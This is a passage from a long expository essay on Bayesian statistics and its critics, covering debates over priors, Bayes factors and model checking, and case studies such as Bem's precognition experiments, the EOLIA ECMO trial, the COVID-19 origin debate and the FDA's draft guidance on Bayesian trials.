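Gelman and Shalizi also reject the usual view that a prior measures a statistician's belief. If it did, a statistician who knows a model is false should give all its settings a total probability of 0, not 1. They treat the prior as one more assumption, which helps stabilise the estimates and can be tested with the rest of the model in a predictive check. They distrust probabilities for whole models partly because these can depend heavily on features of the prior that hardly affect the estimates within each model. The Bayes factor for Mercury, for example,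 depended heavily on the width of the Newtonian prior. When two models both seem plausible, Gelman and Shalizi would rather build a larger one that includes both. For example, political scientists had used data from Norway and Sweden to compare the theory that voters prefer the nearest party with the theory that they prefer a more extreme party on their own side. Gelman would instead use a model in which voters do some of each.

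### What the critics replied

John Kruschke, a psychologist at Indiana University, agrees that analysts need predictive checks to get beyond their first list of models, but denies that this takes them outside Bayesian reasoning. Kruschke (2012) wants the check to end with Bayesian estimation of an expanded model, which would avoid relying on a "non-Bayesian deus ex machina". The voting study shows the appeal of this, because the model with varying slopes includes the common-slope model as the case of zero variation. If the researchers had started with the larger model, conditionalisation alone would have moved probability away from zero variation. But they did not start with it, and after they adopted it, new data required an even larger model. Kruschke's proposal explains how to evaluate an expansion once someone has thought of it.

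In their *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’* (2013), Gelman and Shalizi concede that Kruschke may be right that a person looking at a graph is making an inference a Bayesian could formalise. They imagine programming a computer to do the whole analysis. It could fit models, and they can just about imagine it expanding them, but they do not see how it would notice a discrepancy without a "homunculus" to look at the results.

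Mayo (2013), in *The error-statistical philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, welcomed the argument as a step towards her own philosophy of severe tests but thought it incomplete. She points out that a failed check shows only that something is wrong in the prior or the likelihood, which is Duhem's problem again. In the hospital example, the difference between the two halves of the trial refutes the constant rate but does not show that the surgeons were responsible, because sicker patients might have arrived later. Mayo gives the example of the Durbin–Watson test, which checks for correlation between successive errors. Analysts who reject independence often conclude that the errors have the one form of dependence the test was designed to detect, although other forms could have produced the same result.

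She therefore wants a planned sequence of tests that examine the assumptions separately, and she warns that a graph that seems to show one fault may reflect another. She also asks what it means for a prior to fail. If the prior represents beliefs, those beliefs might be false, but if it was chosen for mathematical convenience, it is unclear what has been refuted. Gelman and Shalizi admit that they have no settled rule for deciding when a discrepancy is large enough to matter, and say they still struggle with this in their applied work.

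Richard Morey and two colleagues raised a related objection. They argued that if the prior is only a device for stabilising estimates, it is hard to say what the posterior means, or why anyone should trust data simulated from it. Gelman and Shalizi accept part of this, since refuting an assumption doesn't teach us much if nobody was committed to it.

In *How to practise Bayesian statistics outside the Bayesian church*, Borsboom and Haig (2013) separate Bayesian statistics from the philosophy of Bayesianism, which they say is mainly about choosing between theories, not fitting models. They also want an account of how scientists construct and confirm models, as well as how they criticise them, and the rejoinder agrees that this is missing. Borsboom still separates the two in *In defense of frequentism* (2025), where he says he regularly uses Bayesian statistics and has no objection to Bayes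 factors, then explains why he is not a Bayesian.

Senn (2013), in *Comment on Gelman and Shalizi*, found two other gaps, according to Gelman and Shalizi's rejoinder. Other methods of stabilising estimates could have produced similar results in the voting study, so its success is not specifically evidence for Bayes' theorem. Gelman and Shalizi agree, and call the particular advantages of Bayesian inference "second-order benefits". Senn also argues that analysts who keep revising a model until it fits have not followed the procedure their final calculation assumes. That calculation treats the last model as if they had chosen it in advance, so it may understate the uncertainty. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody knows how much this matters.

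### The Bayesian workflow

Statisticians have since described much more of the work done before and after applying Bayes' theorem. *Bayesian statistics and modelling* (2021), by van de Schoot, Depaoli and colleagues, describes a typical workflow with three main steps: choosing a prior, choosing a likelihood, and combining both with the data to get a posterior. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), by Gelman, Aki Vehtari and colleagues, adds many steps before and after these. Before using the real data, analysts simulate data from the prior to see whether it allows absurdities, such as adults five metres tall. They also simulate data from known parameter values and check that their software can recover those values. After fitting the model, they run predictive checks, revise the model and repeat the process, keeping the abandoned models for comparison.

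In one example, statisticians modelled how often professional golfers hole a putt from different distances. A standard statistical curve fitted the data poorly, so they replaced it with a geometric model, in which the ball goes in if the golfer hits it at a sufficiently accurate angle. This model fitted well with only one unknown, the typical size of the error in the angle. It did not fit a later and much larger set of data, so they added a second unknown for errors in how hard the golfer hits the ball. Bayes' theorem helped them estimate the size of these errors, but the idea of using geometry came from thinking about golf.

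Some researchers have begun to automate model criticism. In CriticAL (2024), Michael Li and colleagues had a language model propose test statistics that might reveal discrepancies between a fitted model and the data, then tested whether each discrepancy was larger than chance would explain. This makes criticism less dependent on human judgement, but conditionalising on the original data would not have produced the language model's suggestions.

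### Inventing hypotheses and the cost of updating

Chapman thinks Bayesians have solved a small and easy problem. In *Thinking about thinking* (2013), he says that anyone applying the theorem must first decide what the hypotheses are and what counts as evidence, and that this is often most of the work. Someone looking for the cause of manic depression could in principle consider, for every grain of sand in the universe, the hypothesis that this grain is responsible. Nobody does, because background knowledge rules out such ideas before any calculation starts.

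He gives an example from his own research. As a student he worked on getting a robot to plan a sequence of actions, such as stacking three blocks in a given order when it can move only one at a time. After a year of false starts, he restated the problem in a branch of logic he happened to have studied, which led him to a method he could prove always worked. Throughout, he had been uncertain about whether a solution existed and which approach to try, but he thinks those uncertainties were too vague for probabilities to be useful. He grants that he might have used Bayesian reasoning unconsciously, but compares assuming so without evidence to explaining the Big Bang by saying that God did it.

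Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in *On first looking into Chapman’s “Pop Bayesianism”* that Bayesianism is a theory of knowledge and more than a formula. Howson's comparison with deductive logic is a better answer. Popper had no method for inventing conjectures either, so it is unfair to single out Bayesians for lacking one. This is a good defence of Bayes' theorem as a way to weigh evidence, but it does not defend Yudkowsky's claim that the theorem subsumes the experimental method, because designing an experiment includes deciding which possibilities it should distinguish between.

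Chapman's other complaint is about the amount of calculation required. A person with opinions about n yes-or-no questions needs a probability for each of the 2^n combinations of answers. For 30 questions that is more than a billion probabilities, and for 300 it is about 2 × 10^90, which exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. Exact conditionalisation would require adjusting all of them after every observation. Chapman and his colleague Philip Agre wrote programs that acted effectively in uncertain surroundings without storing any probabilities, by checking those surroundings whenever information was needed.

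Bayesians can reduce the computation by assuming that most questions are largely unrelated. If each of the 30 questions depends directly on at most three others, a suitably arranged network needs no more than 240 probabilities. They can also approximate the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves randomly among the possible parameter values and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Gelman and Shalizi credit the rise of applied Bayesian statistics to such methods. But somebody has to decide which connections to leave out, and a good approximation for one model of voters does not show that a scientist's opinions as a whole approximate the Bayesian ideal.

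Richard Ngo, who researches and writes about artificial intelligence, doubts that the Bayesian ideal is the right kind of thing to approximate. In *Against strong bayesianism*, he compares the ideal to Blockhead, an imaginary machine that converses by looking up a stored reply to anything a person could say. Blockhead would give the right answers without doing anything like thinking. Ngo suspects that a reasoner who starts with a list of every possible universe has similarly avoided the task that scientists find hard.

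### Theories that are true by degrees

In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), an essay that shares its title with Glymour's, Ngo objects to the assumption that every hypothesis is simply true or false. Like Deutsch, he points out that physicists do not regard their best theories as exactly true. General relativity conflicts with quantum mechanics, so a strict Bayesian should give it a probability close to 0, along with Newton's mechanics and Aristotle's. Ngo thinks it would be absurd to call general relativity false in the same sense as the others, since it describes much of the world's structure and is much closer to the truth. He proposes that scientists judge whole models by how true they are. For example, "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, although it wrongly implies that every point on the surface, including the mountaintops, is equally far from the centre.

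Ngo adds that Bayesian language fits the discovery of theories badly. He says that if everyone with a doctorate in fundamental physics had contributed one usable bit of evidence, physicists would have unified quantum theory and gravity many times over. A Bayesian can reply that they have had hardly any usable bits, because the rival theories mostly make the same predictions for every affordable experiment. This reply explains why physicists can't choose between the candidates, but Ngo's point is that they spend most of their effort constructing candidates.

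In a reply to the essay, John Wentworth, another researcher, made the best objection to degrees of truth. If a shop said to be 500 metres away is really 520 metres away, the useful quantity is the error of 20 metres, not a degree of truth. Another commenter suggested measuring how true a model is by how much random error one has to add to its predictions to make them as accurate as possible. Bayesians can give ordinary probabilities to claims about such errors, because each claim is either true or false. For example, it is true that Newton's theory predicts the advance of Mercury's perihelion to within a minute of arc a century, but false that it does so to within ten seconds, since the discrepancy is 43 seconds.

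This answers Ngo wherever people can say in advance which errors matter to them. Gelman and Shalizi similarly ask whether a model is accurate enough in the respects that concern them. This answer is less satisfactory for a theory as a whole. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets quite well with circles that do not exist, and a list of its errors would not reveal that the Earth moves. Ngo wants a measure that would reflect such failures, but admits he cannot define one. For now, he regards Bayesian reasoning as correct for the special case in which people have already constructed all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one is true.

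## Published analyses in which the prior changed the answer

In several public disputes, analysts have applied Bayes' theorem to much the same evidence and reached opposite or very different conclusions. Some of these disagreements came from the priors, but others were blamed on the priors when they came from the likelihoods.

### How the width of a prior changes a Bayes factor

Suppose a researcher takes 100 measurements to test whether an average effect is zero. The measurements have an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average, is therefore 0.1, so the result is 2.5 standard errors from zero. A conventional significance test gives a p-value of 0.012, which most journals would accept as evidence of an effect.

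A Bayesian compares the hypothesis of no effect with the hypothesis of some effect, and the second needs a prior for how large the effect might be. If that prior is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation w, the Bayes factor in favour of an effect is

√(s² / (s² + w²)) × e^((z²/2) × w² / (s² + w²))

where s is the standard error and z is the number of standard errors from zero. The table gives the result for three values of w, with the best estimate of the effect if there is one.

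| Standard deviation of prior | Bayes factor | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.4 to 1 for an effect | 0.125 |
| 1 | 2.2 to 1 for an effect | 0.248 |
| 10 | 4.4 to 1 for no effect | 0.250 |

Between the second row and the third, the estimate barely moves, but the Bayes factor switches from favouring one hypothesis to favouring the other. This is the kind of sensitivity that worries Gelman and Shalizi. A prior with a standard deviation of 10 gives most of its probability to effects larger than 5 in either direction, which the data almost rule out, so its Occam factor is much smaller. Estimation avoids the problem because it compares only the values near 0.25 with each other, and both of the wider priors are almost flat there. With more data, even the first row's estimate would soon agree with the others. But the Bayes factors in the last two rows would still differ by a factor of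 about ten after a million measurements, although this matters little once both are enormous.

Even with a prior chosen to suit the hypothesis of an effect, no bell-curve prior centred on zero gives a Bayes factor above 5.5 in favour of an effect for this result. That is weaker evidence than many people would expect from a p-value of 0.012.

Only the ratio of w to s affects the Bayes factor, so collecting more data has the same effect as widening the prior if the result stays 2.5 standard errors from zero. With w at 1, the data favour an effect by 2.2 to 1 after 100 measurements, but no effect by 4.4 to 1 after 10,000 and by 44 to 1 after a million. The p-value is 0.012 each time. This conflict between the p-value and the Bayes factor is called Lindley's paradox, after Dennis Lindley's 1957 description of it. After a million measurements the average would be only 0.0025, which is close to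 what "no effect" predicts and far smaller than almost any effect the prior allowed for. Whether that is a good reason to prefer "no effect" depends on whether anyone seriously expected effects as large as 1.

### Bem's experiments on precognition

In 2011 Daryl Bem, a social psychologist at Cornell University, published nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants that appeared to show that people can sense the future. In the first, 100 participants guessed which of two curtains on a screen would have a picture behind it, and a computer then chose the position at random. When the picture was erotic, they guessed correctly 53.1 per cent of the time. Bem reported statistically significant results in eight of the nine experiments.

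In *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) reanalysed ten of Bem's tests using Bayes factors. Their prior for the size of a precognitive effect, measured in standard deviations, was a Cauchy distribution, which resembles a bell curve with much thicker tails. They used it as a default meant to represent a lack of knowledge. One test favoured precognition by more than 3 to 1, three favoured its absence by more than 3 to 1, and the other six were close to neutral.

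They kept this prior separate from their view of how probable precognition was. For illustration, they gave precognition a probability of 10^−20, partly because casinos still make money. Evidence favouring it by 19 to 1 would raise that to only 1.9 × 10^−19. The Bayes factors did not depend on this probability, so someone more sympathetic to Bem could combine them with a higher one.

Bem and two Bayesian statisticians, Utts and Johnson, replied in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?* that the default prior put a probability of 0.57 on effects of 0.8 or more and 0.06 on effects above 10. Typical effects in psychology are between 0.2 and 0.3, and if precognition were as strong as the default prior suggested, its existence would not be in dispute. They substituted a bell curve with 90 per cent of its probability between −0.5 and 0.5, which raised the Bayes factor for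 the first experiment from 1.6 to 4.9. Multiplying the factors for all nine experiments gave 13,669 to 1 for precognition under their prior and about 1.6 to 1 against it under the default.

Wagenmakers and colleagues reported that their conclusions survived a wide range of priors, but Bem and colleagues objected that the range included only wide Cauchy distributions. A Cauchy distribution as narrow as Bem and colleagues' own bell-curve prior gave 1,964 to 1 for precognition. Wagenmakers stood by the original robustness check in a rebuttal on Bayesian Spectacles, *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*. A later critique, *Why Bayesian Psychologists Should Change the Way They Use the Bayes Factor*, agrees with Bem and colleagues on one point, that psychologists who rely on default priors fail to put what they know into the analysis.

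Bem and his co-authors had the better argument about the width of the prior, but the gap between 13,669 and 0.6 comes mostly from multiplying the nine experiments' Bayes factors together. In a typical experiment the two priors gave Bayes factors that differed by a factor of only about three, and three to the ninth power is nearly 20,000. Multiplying the Bayes factors assumes that each experiment has its own effect size and that the first eight results give no information about the ninth effect. If all nine had measured one common effect, a Bayesian would have updated her opinion of its size after each experiment. A rough calculation from the combined result, which was 6.66 standard errors from zero, then gives about 100 million to 1 for precognition with the default prior and over 300 million to 1 with the narrower one. These results still differ by a factor of about three, but both favour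 precognition.

So a sceptic could not rely on a wide prior. She needed either a very low prior for precognition itself or a reason to distrust the likelihoods. Wagenmakers and colleagues gave a good reason to distrust them, which was that Bem may have chosen some of his tests after seeing the data. His first experiment used several kinds of picture, and only the erotic ones produced an effect. In two experiments he also checked for differences between men and women, although he acknowledged that earlier research had found no systematic ones. Every calculation described so far assumes that he chose all the reported tests in advance. If he did not, the results were much more probable in the absence of precognition than the calculations imply, whichever prior one uses.

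New data settled most of this. *Correcting the Past* (Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues, 2012) reported seven repeats of Bem's memory experiments, with 3,289 participants, and found no effect. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) reported a repeat of the picture experiment, run after 29 experts, about half of them sympathetic to Bem's interpretation, had agreed on the design. The researchers registered three priors beforehand: one spread evenly over all success rates above 50 per cent, one matching the prior of Bem and his co-authors, and one based on Bem's original results. Participants guessed correctly in 49.89 per cent of 37,836 trials. With each prior, the data favoured pure chance by more than 25 to 1.

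A still larger project produced an instance of Lindley's paradox. Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, also failed to reproduce Bem's effect, but in one study of 127,000 trials people guessed correctly only 49.65 per cent of the time, which is 2.5 standard errors below chance (p = 0.013). If we spread a prior evenly over all success rates from 0 to 100 per cent, the result favours chance by about 13 to 1. If we expect any departure from chance to be around half a percentage point, it favours a departure by nearly 5 to 1. Walleczek and colleagues ran a further 217,800 trials and found a success rate of 50.07 per cent, which is consistent with chance.

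### A trial of artificial lungs

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps a patient's blood through a machine that adds oxygen and removes carbon dioxide. The EOLIA trial assigned 249 patients with severe acute respiratory distress syndrome, whose lungs could not supply enough oxygen, either to immediate ECMO or to ordinary ventilation with ECMO as a last resort. According to the review *Extracorporeal Life Support*, 44 of 124 patients in the ECMO group died within 60 days, compared with 57 of 125 in the ventilation group. The relative risk was 0.76, meaning that ECMO patients were about a quarter less likely to die, but the investigators reported no significant difference because the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.04 and the p-value was 0.09.

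In a 2018 Bayesian reanalysis, Ewan Goligher and colleagues used priors ranging from strongly sceptical to strongly enthusiastic about ECMO. Depending on the prior, the probability that ECMO reduced deaths at all ranged from 88 to 99 per cent, and the probability that it cut the risk of death by a third or more ranged from 0 to 48 per cent.

A simplified calculation shows how these ranges arise. It starts from the published relative risk and assumes that its logarithm is normally distributed. The sceptical prior is centred on no effect and the enthusiastic prior on a one-third reduction in risk. Each prior gives a 95 per cent probability that the true relative risk is within a factor of about 1.5 of the prior's centre.

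| Prior | Estimated relative risk | Probability of any reduction | Probability of a one-third reduction or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.76 | 95% | 22% |
| Sceptical | 0.84 | 91% | 4% |
| Enthusiastic | 0.72 | 99% | 27% |

ECMO is probably beneficial under all three priors, so a favourable prior does not explain the change from "no significant difference" to "probably saves lives". The results differ because the significance test measures how surprising the data would be if ECMO made no difference, while the Bayesian calculation gives the probability of a benefit. The choice of prior matters much more for the probability of a large benefit, which a hospital would want to know before paying for the equipment and training.

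All three priors, however, give no probability to the hypothesis that ECMO makes exactly no difference. Suppose a doctor gives that hypothesis a probability of one half and spreads the other half as the sceptical prior does. The data then favour an effect by only 1.5 to 1, and her probability that ECMO reduces deaths is about 54 per cent, compared with 91 per cent under the sceptical prior alone. Arguably, a powerful treatment never has exactly zero effect, and that seems right in this case. But allowing for zero effect changes the answer more than switching from the sceptical prior to the enthusiastic one.

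*Efficacy and Safety of Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation in Patients under Mechanical Ventilation*, a health technology assessment, criticises the reanalysis because it was planned only after the results were known, and because most of its priors were "highly flexible". The first criticism is fair. The second is weaker, since reporting several priors shows readers how much the choice matters, and even the most sceptical prior left a high probability of some benefit. Neither criticism addresses the most serious problem with the data. *Extracorporeal Gas Exchange for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* notes that 28 per cent of the control group eventually received ECMO, which probably made the two groups' death rates more similar. Correcting for this requires changing the likelihood.

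Conventional trials also depend on prior judgements, although these are not called priors. The planners of EOLIA chose the number of patients by assuming that ECMO would lower mortality by 20 percentage points, an effect that *Extracorporeal Life Support* calls unrealistic. They also ended the trial after recruiting three quarters of the planned patients, under a rule for stopping trials that seem unlikely to succeed. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* describes a Bayesian alternative, in which a trial stops for failure only if the results would discourage someone with an enthusiastic prior, and for success only if they would convince a sceptic. After seeing the EOLIA results, an enthusiast would have been 99 per cent sure that ECMO worked, so by that standard the trial should have continued.

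### The origin of COVID-19

The widest published disagreement is over whether the virus that causes COVID-19 spread to people from animals or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Rootclaim, a company that publishes Bayesian analyses of disputed questions, had concluded that a laboratory escape was much more probable. Its founder, Saar Wilf, bet $100,000 on a public debate against Peter Miller, who argued for an animal origin. Both judges decided in Miller's favour in early 2024.

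The debaters and the judges all put numbers on their reasoning. In an account of the debate, Scott Alexander compared their odds with his own and another blogger's, and found that the six estimates spanned 23 orders of magnitude. Miller's figure was so extreme that Alexander did not take it entirely seriously, but the other five still spanned about seven.

Differences in priors cannot explain most of a gap like this. Prior probabilities of 1 per cent and 99 per cent for a laboratory escape differ in their odds by a factor of about 10,000, and few people start that far apart. In 2021 the physician Steven Quay gave a laboratory origin a prior of about 1 per cent and a posterior of 99.8 per cent. His likelihood ratios must therefore have multiplied to tens of thousands in favour of a laboratory origin, while Miller's were overwhelmingly against it.

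The most important disagreement was about the Huanan seafood market, where doctors found the first known cluster of cases. Miller argued that if the virus had come from a laboratory, there was only about one chance in 10,000 that the first cluster would appear at that market rather than elsewhere in Wuhan. Wilf answered that an outbreak would probably first be noticed in a place like a crowded indoor market, wherever the virus came from. An analyst who agreed with Wilf and put the chance at one in ten would differ from Miller by a factor of 1,000 on this evidence alone. Bayes' theorem cannot show which estimate is right. To settle that, they would have to find out how other outbreaks spread through markets and how hard doctors looked for cases elsewhere in the city.

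Smaller differences also accumulate, as they did with Bem's nine experiments. If two analysts consider ten pieces of evidence and differ by a factor of five on each, always in the same direction, their final odds will differ by a factor of nearly ten million. Multiplying the likelihood ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, given each hypothesis. If investigators concentrated their search around the market, the cases found near it and the traces of the virus on its stalls might both partly reflect that decision. Counting them separately would then exaggerate the evidence for an animal origin. Someone who favours a laboratory origin can make the same mistake by counting several features of the virus's genome separately.

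Analysts have some choice about which information goes into the prior and which into the likelihood. One might start with the general frequency of laboratory accidents and treat the outbreak's location in a city with a major coronavirus laboratory as evidence. Another might include the location in the prior. If both reason consistently, they will reach the same posterior, but a reader who compares only their priors will think they disagree.

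These three cases cannot show how often a different prior would change a published conclusion, because they are known precisely because the analysts disagreed. The Mercury calculation is more reassuring, since every reasonable prior favoured Einstein, but Jefferys and Berger also chose that case rather than sampling it at random. To measure the frequency, someone would have to draw a random sample of published Bayesian analyses, fix a set of alternative priors beforehand, and count how many conclusions changed.

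### Rules for priors in drug trials

Stating a prior makes it easier to see what a disagreement is about. Bem and his co-authors could identify the assumption they objected to, that effect sizes of 0.8 or more were more likely than not, and readers could judge it for themselves. In the COVID-19 debate, anyone can see that the chance of a first cluster at the market needs more research. But stating a prior doesn't stop people from choosing it to get the answer they want, and a company testing its own drug has an obvious reason to do so.

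The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, addressed this problem in a January 2026 draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. The draft recommends that companies specify the whole prior in the trial's protocol and justify it. They should say in advance how they will select earlier studies, so that they cannot pick only the favourable ones, and they should include evidence that suggests the drug does not work. They should also simulate what happens if the new data conflict with the prior, and plan to report how the results change under other priors.

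An explicit prior can include data from earlier trials, though these may outweigh the new data. The FDA expects such priors to be especially useful for rare diseases and for children, where there are few patients to study. The maker of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *Clostridioides difficile* infection, used one to combine its final trial with an earlier trial, and the agency approved the product in 2022.

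For example, suppose 600 of 1,000 adults recovered with a drug, but only 20 of 50 children did in a later trial. If the adult results are used as the prior at full weight, the estimated recovery rate for children is 59 per cent, and the children's own results have hardly affected it. The draft describes several ways to discount the earlier data. One, a power prior, multiplies the weight of each earlier patient by a fixed fraction. If each adult counts one twentieth as much as each child, the adult data have the weight of 50 patients and the estimate is 50 per cent.

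A mixture prior discounts the adult data more heavily when the children's results conflict with them. Suppose we give a probability of one half to the hypothesis that the adult results apply to children, and one half to the hypothesis that they are irrelevant, in which case every recovery rate is equally probable beforehand. A result of 20 recoveries in 50 children is much more surprising under the first hypothesis, whose probability drops to about 11 per cent. The estimated recovery rate for children is then 42 per cent, close to the 40 per cent observed. If 30 of the 50 children had recovered, the adult data would have counted for much more. Somebody still has to choose the initial weight of one half, and the FDA acknowledges that this choice is the main difficulty with the method.

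The draft describes three ways to set the standard for success, which is normally that the posterior probability of a sufficient benefit exceeds some threshold. A company can set the threshold so that an ineffective drug would pass no more than 2.5 per cent of the time, the usual frequentist requirement. If the FDA agrees, it can instead interpret the posterior directly, so that a 98 per cent probability of benefit means a 2 per cent probability that the drug is ineffective. The draft warns that the accuracy of conclusions then "depends strongly on the choice of prior distribution". The company can also base the criterion on a broader assessment of benefits and risks, including the harm of approving an ineffective drug or of not approving an effective one. The frequentist requirement limits the harm from a bad prior but also makes it difficult to benefit from a good one, because using earlier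 trials, even relevant ones, makes a positive result more likely whether or not the drug works in the new patients.

Under these rules, the prior is part of the method and should be supported by evidence. That answers Horgan's complaint about guesswork better than an appeal to coherence does, but it still relies mostly on scientific judgement about which patients and studies are comparable. Experts with the same evidence may still disagree about such priors.

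### A simulated literature

Some reformers hope that Bayesian statistics will make published research more reliable. Romero and Sprenger (2020), in *Scientific self-correction*, tested this with a computer simulation. Simulated researchers repeated the same experiment many times, comparing two groups, and then averaged the published results. The true difference between the groups was either zero or 0.41 standard deviations, a typical effect in psychology. Each group had either 156 or 36 people.

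In one version of the simulated literature, researchers used significance tests and left results unpublished if the p-value was above 0.05. In the other, they calculated Bayes factors and left results unpublished if the factor was between 1/3 and 3. In some runs they also suppressed every result in the unexpected direction. The average covered 25 published experiments.

When researchers published everything, the significance-test and Bayesian literatures gave the same answers. When they suppressed inconclusive results and used groups of 36, the average effect in the significance-test literature was about 0.65, although the true effect was 0.41, because only unusually large differences reached significance. The Bayesian average was nearly correct, or about 0.5 if researchers also suppressed results in the unexpected direction. With both kinds of suppression and no true effect, the significance-test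 literature showed an effect of about 0.55, while the Bayesian literature showed only a weak one.

The Bayesian literature did better because a Bayes factor can favour the hypothesis of no effect, so researchers published results close to zero as well as large ones. Both literatures combined the experiments using the same conventional average, not conditionalisation, so the advantage came from the rule about what to publish. Romero and Sprenger found that significance tests became about as accurate once researchers published 20 to 30 per cent of their non-significant results. They also note that other frequentist methods might help, and that significance tests sometimes did better when the Bayes factors had a stricter cut-off (1/6 and 6).

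The result also depends on researchers being willing to publish evidence of no effect. Romero and Sprenger think researchers would be more willing if their statistical methods could measure such evidence. But a drug company may be no more willing to publish strong evidence that its product fails than weak evidence that it works.

The width of the prior also matters. Romero and Sprenger used a fairly wide Cauchy prior. Under the narrower prior that Bem and his co-authors recommended, even two groups of 36 with identical averages would have favoured no effect by only 1.6 to 1. That ratio falls in the range that researchers left unpublished, so none of the small experiments could have added evidence of no effect to the literature. The narrower prior is more realistic for psychology, but with samples this small it would remove the evidence that made the Bayesian literature more accurate.

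## Surveys of researchers' priors and of how they revise them

Romero and Sprenger gave all their simulated researchers the same prior, but real researchers would disagree about which one to use. Statisticians can measure this disagreement by interviewing researchers and turning their expectations into probability distributions, a procedure called prior elicitation. Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues (2022), in *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference*, elicited priors from six psychologists and applied them to 1,710 published tests. They did not choose these tests for being controversial, so their results are a better guide to how often the prior matters than the disputes over precognition and COVID-19.

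### Six experts' priors

The six experts worked at the University of Amsterdam, two each in social psychology, cognitive neuroscience and developmental psychology. Stefan and colleagues asked them to imagine a real effect, in the expected direction, that people in their field would call small to medium. Each expert placed virtual chips on a grid of effect sizes, putting more on the values they thought more plausible. Software then fitted a curve to the chips, and the expert could adjust it.

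The six experts evidently meant different things by "small to medium". Five centred their priors for a difference between averages at values from 0.31 to 0.60 standard deviations, while the sixth, a social psychologist, chose 0.10. By the usual convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, but three of the experts put more than 70 per cent of their probability above 0.5.

These differences can change which hypothesis a weak result favours. Suppose 25 people show an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.2. If we approximate the experts' priors by bell curves, the result favours an effect by about 1.4 to 1 for the expert who expected 0.10, and favours no effect by about 3 to 1 for the one who expected 0.60. But for most pairs of priors, the Bayes factors favoured the same hypothesis in over 90 per cent of the tests. The lowest agreement was 77.5 per cent for correlations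 and 87.7 per cent for differences between averages, both involving the expert who expected very small effects.

The choice of expert's prior more often affected whether the evidence counted as strong, which Stefan and colleagues defined as a Bayes factor above 10 or below 1/10. Several pairs of priors gave the same answer in 80 per cent of tests or fewer, and one pair did so in only 47 per cent. However, no test gave strong evidence for an effect under one prior and strong evidence against it under another. When the Bayes factors differed by a large amount, they were usually all large. For a correlation of 0.3 among 260 people, two experts' priors gave Bayes factors of 110,157 and 60,436, a difference that would not change anyone's decision.

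Stefan and colleagues conclude that people easily overstate the danger from experts' idiosyncrasies. This supports the practical claim that scientists should calculate with explicit priors. But all six experts were told to assume that the effect existed, so none had to answer the most divisive question, which is how probable it was. In the dispute over precognition, that probability mattered more than the expected size of the effect. Six people from one university, asked about effects in general, may also differ less than rival experts would about a particular theory.

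Experts can also agree with one another and be wrong. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) compared forecasts by researchers and other people with the studies' later results. The forecasts came from a website where social scientists describe their projects and ask for predictions. It collected 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects between 2020 and 2024, and results were available for 66 of them. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics did slightly better than other people, though expertise in the particular field did not help.

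More confident forecasters were less accurate, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use such forecasts as priors, because the worst priors would tend to take the most data to outweigh. An analyst could reduce the problem by averaging many people's forecasts and widening the resulting distribution, but she would then be using the record of past forecasts to correct what the experts say they believe.

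### Psychologists before and after a replication

McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, studied how researchers revise their opinions. First, 1,820 psychologists, from graduate students upwards, read summaries of published findings that other teams were retesting with much larger samples. One finding was that Americans expect a rich person to live further north in an imaginary city than a poor person, while people in Hong Kong expect the reverse. The psychologists estimated the true size of each effect and the probability that it was larger than 0.1 standard deviations. McDiarmid counted anything smaller as trivial. Between 12 and 18 months later, the psychologists read the new results and answered the same questions. The final analysis covered 1,096 people, who had each judged up to three findings.

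McDiarmid turned each person's two initial answers into a bell curve to work out what a Bayesian would have concluded. Suppose a psychologist's best estimate is 0.25 and she thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the effect exceeds 0.1. The bell curve that fits both answers has a standard deviation of about 0.145. The replication then finds an effect of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. Under Bayes' theorem, her new estimate should be the average of the two estimates, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation). The weights are about 48 for her prior and 400 for the replication, so her new estimate should be 0.07, and her probability that the effect exceeds 0.1 should fall from 85 to 27 per cent.

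The table gives the average probability, in per cent, that an effect was larger than 0.1. McDiarmid separated the cases in which a person's probability should fall, according to the calculation, from those in which it should rise. In the first stage, some randomly chosen participants had also said what they would conclude from various possible results, and the third column comes from their answers.

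| | Before | Predicted | After | Bayesian answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should fall | 63 | 31 | 28 | 5 |
| Should rise | 68 | 70 | 80 | 97 |

The psychologists revised their probabilities in the right direction, and by at least as much as they had predicted. But they moved only about 60 per cent of the way to the Bayesian answer when their probabilities should have fallen, and about 40 per cent when they should have risen. The shortfall looks larger in odds. Someone whose answers matched the averages in the first row would have divided the odds by between 4 and 5 after seeing the new evidence, while the Bayesian calculation divides them by about 30.

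Gordon and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Can scientists change their minds?*, stress that personal investment in a finding did not undermine psychologists' updating. People who wanted an effect to be real lowered their probabilities more than others did, mainly because they had started higher. When McDiarmid compared people with equal priors, the more invested ones ended up more confident, but only very slightly. Confident believers also showed little sign of becoming more critical of a replication's methods once they knew its result had gone against them. Self-rated expertise on confirmation bias made no difference, and people who scored higher on a questionnaire about intellectual humility revised their beliefs slightly more.

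### Error or reasonable distrust

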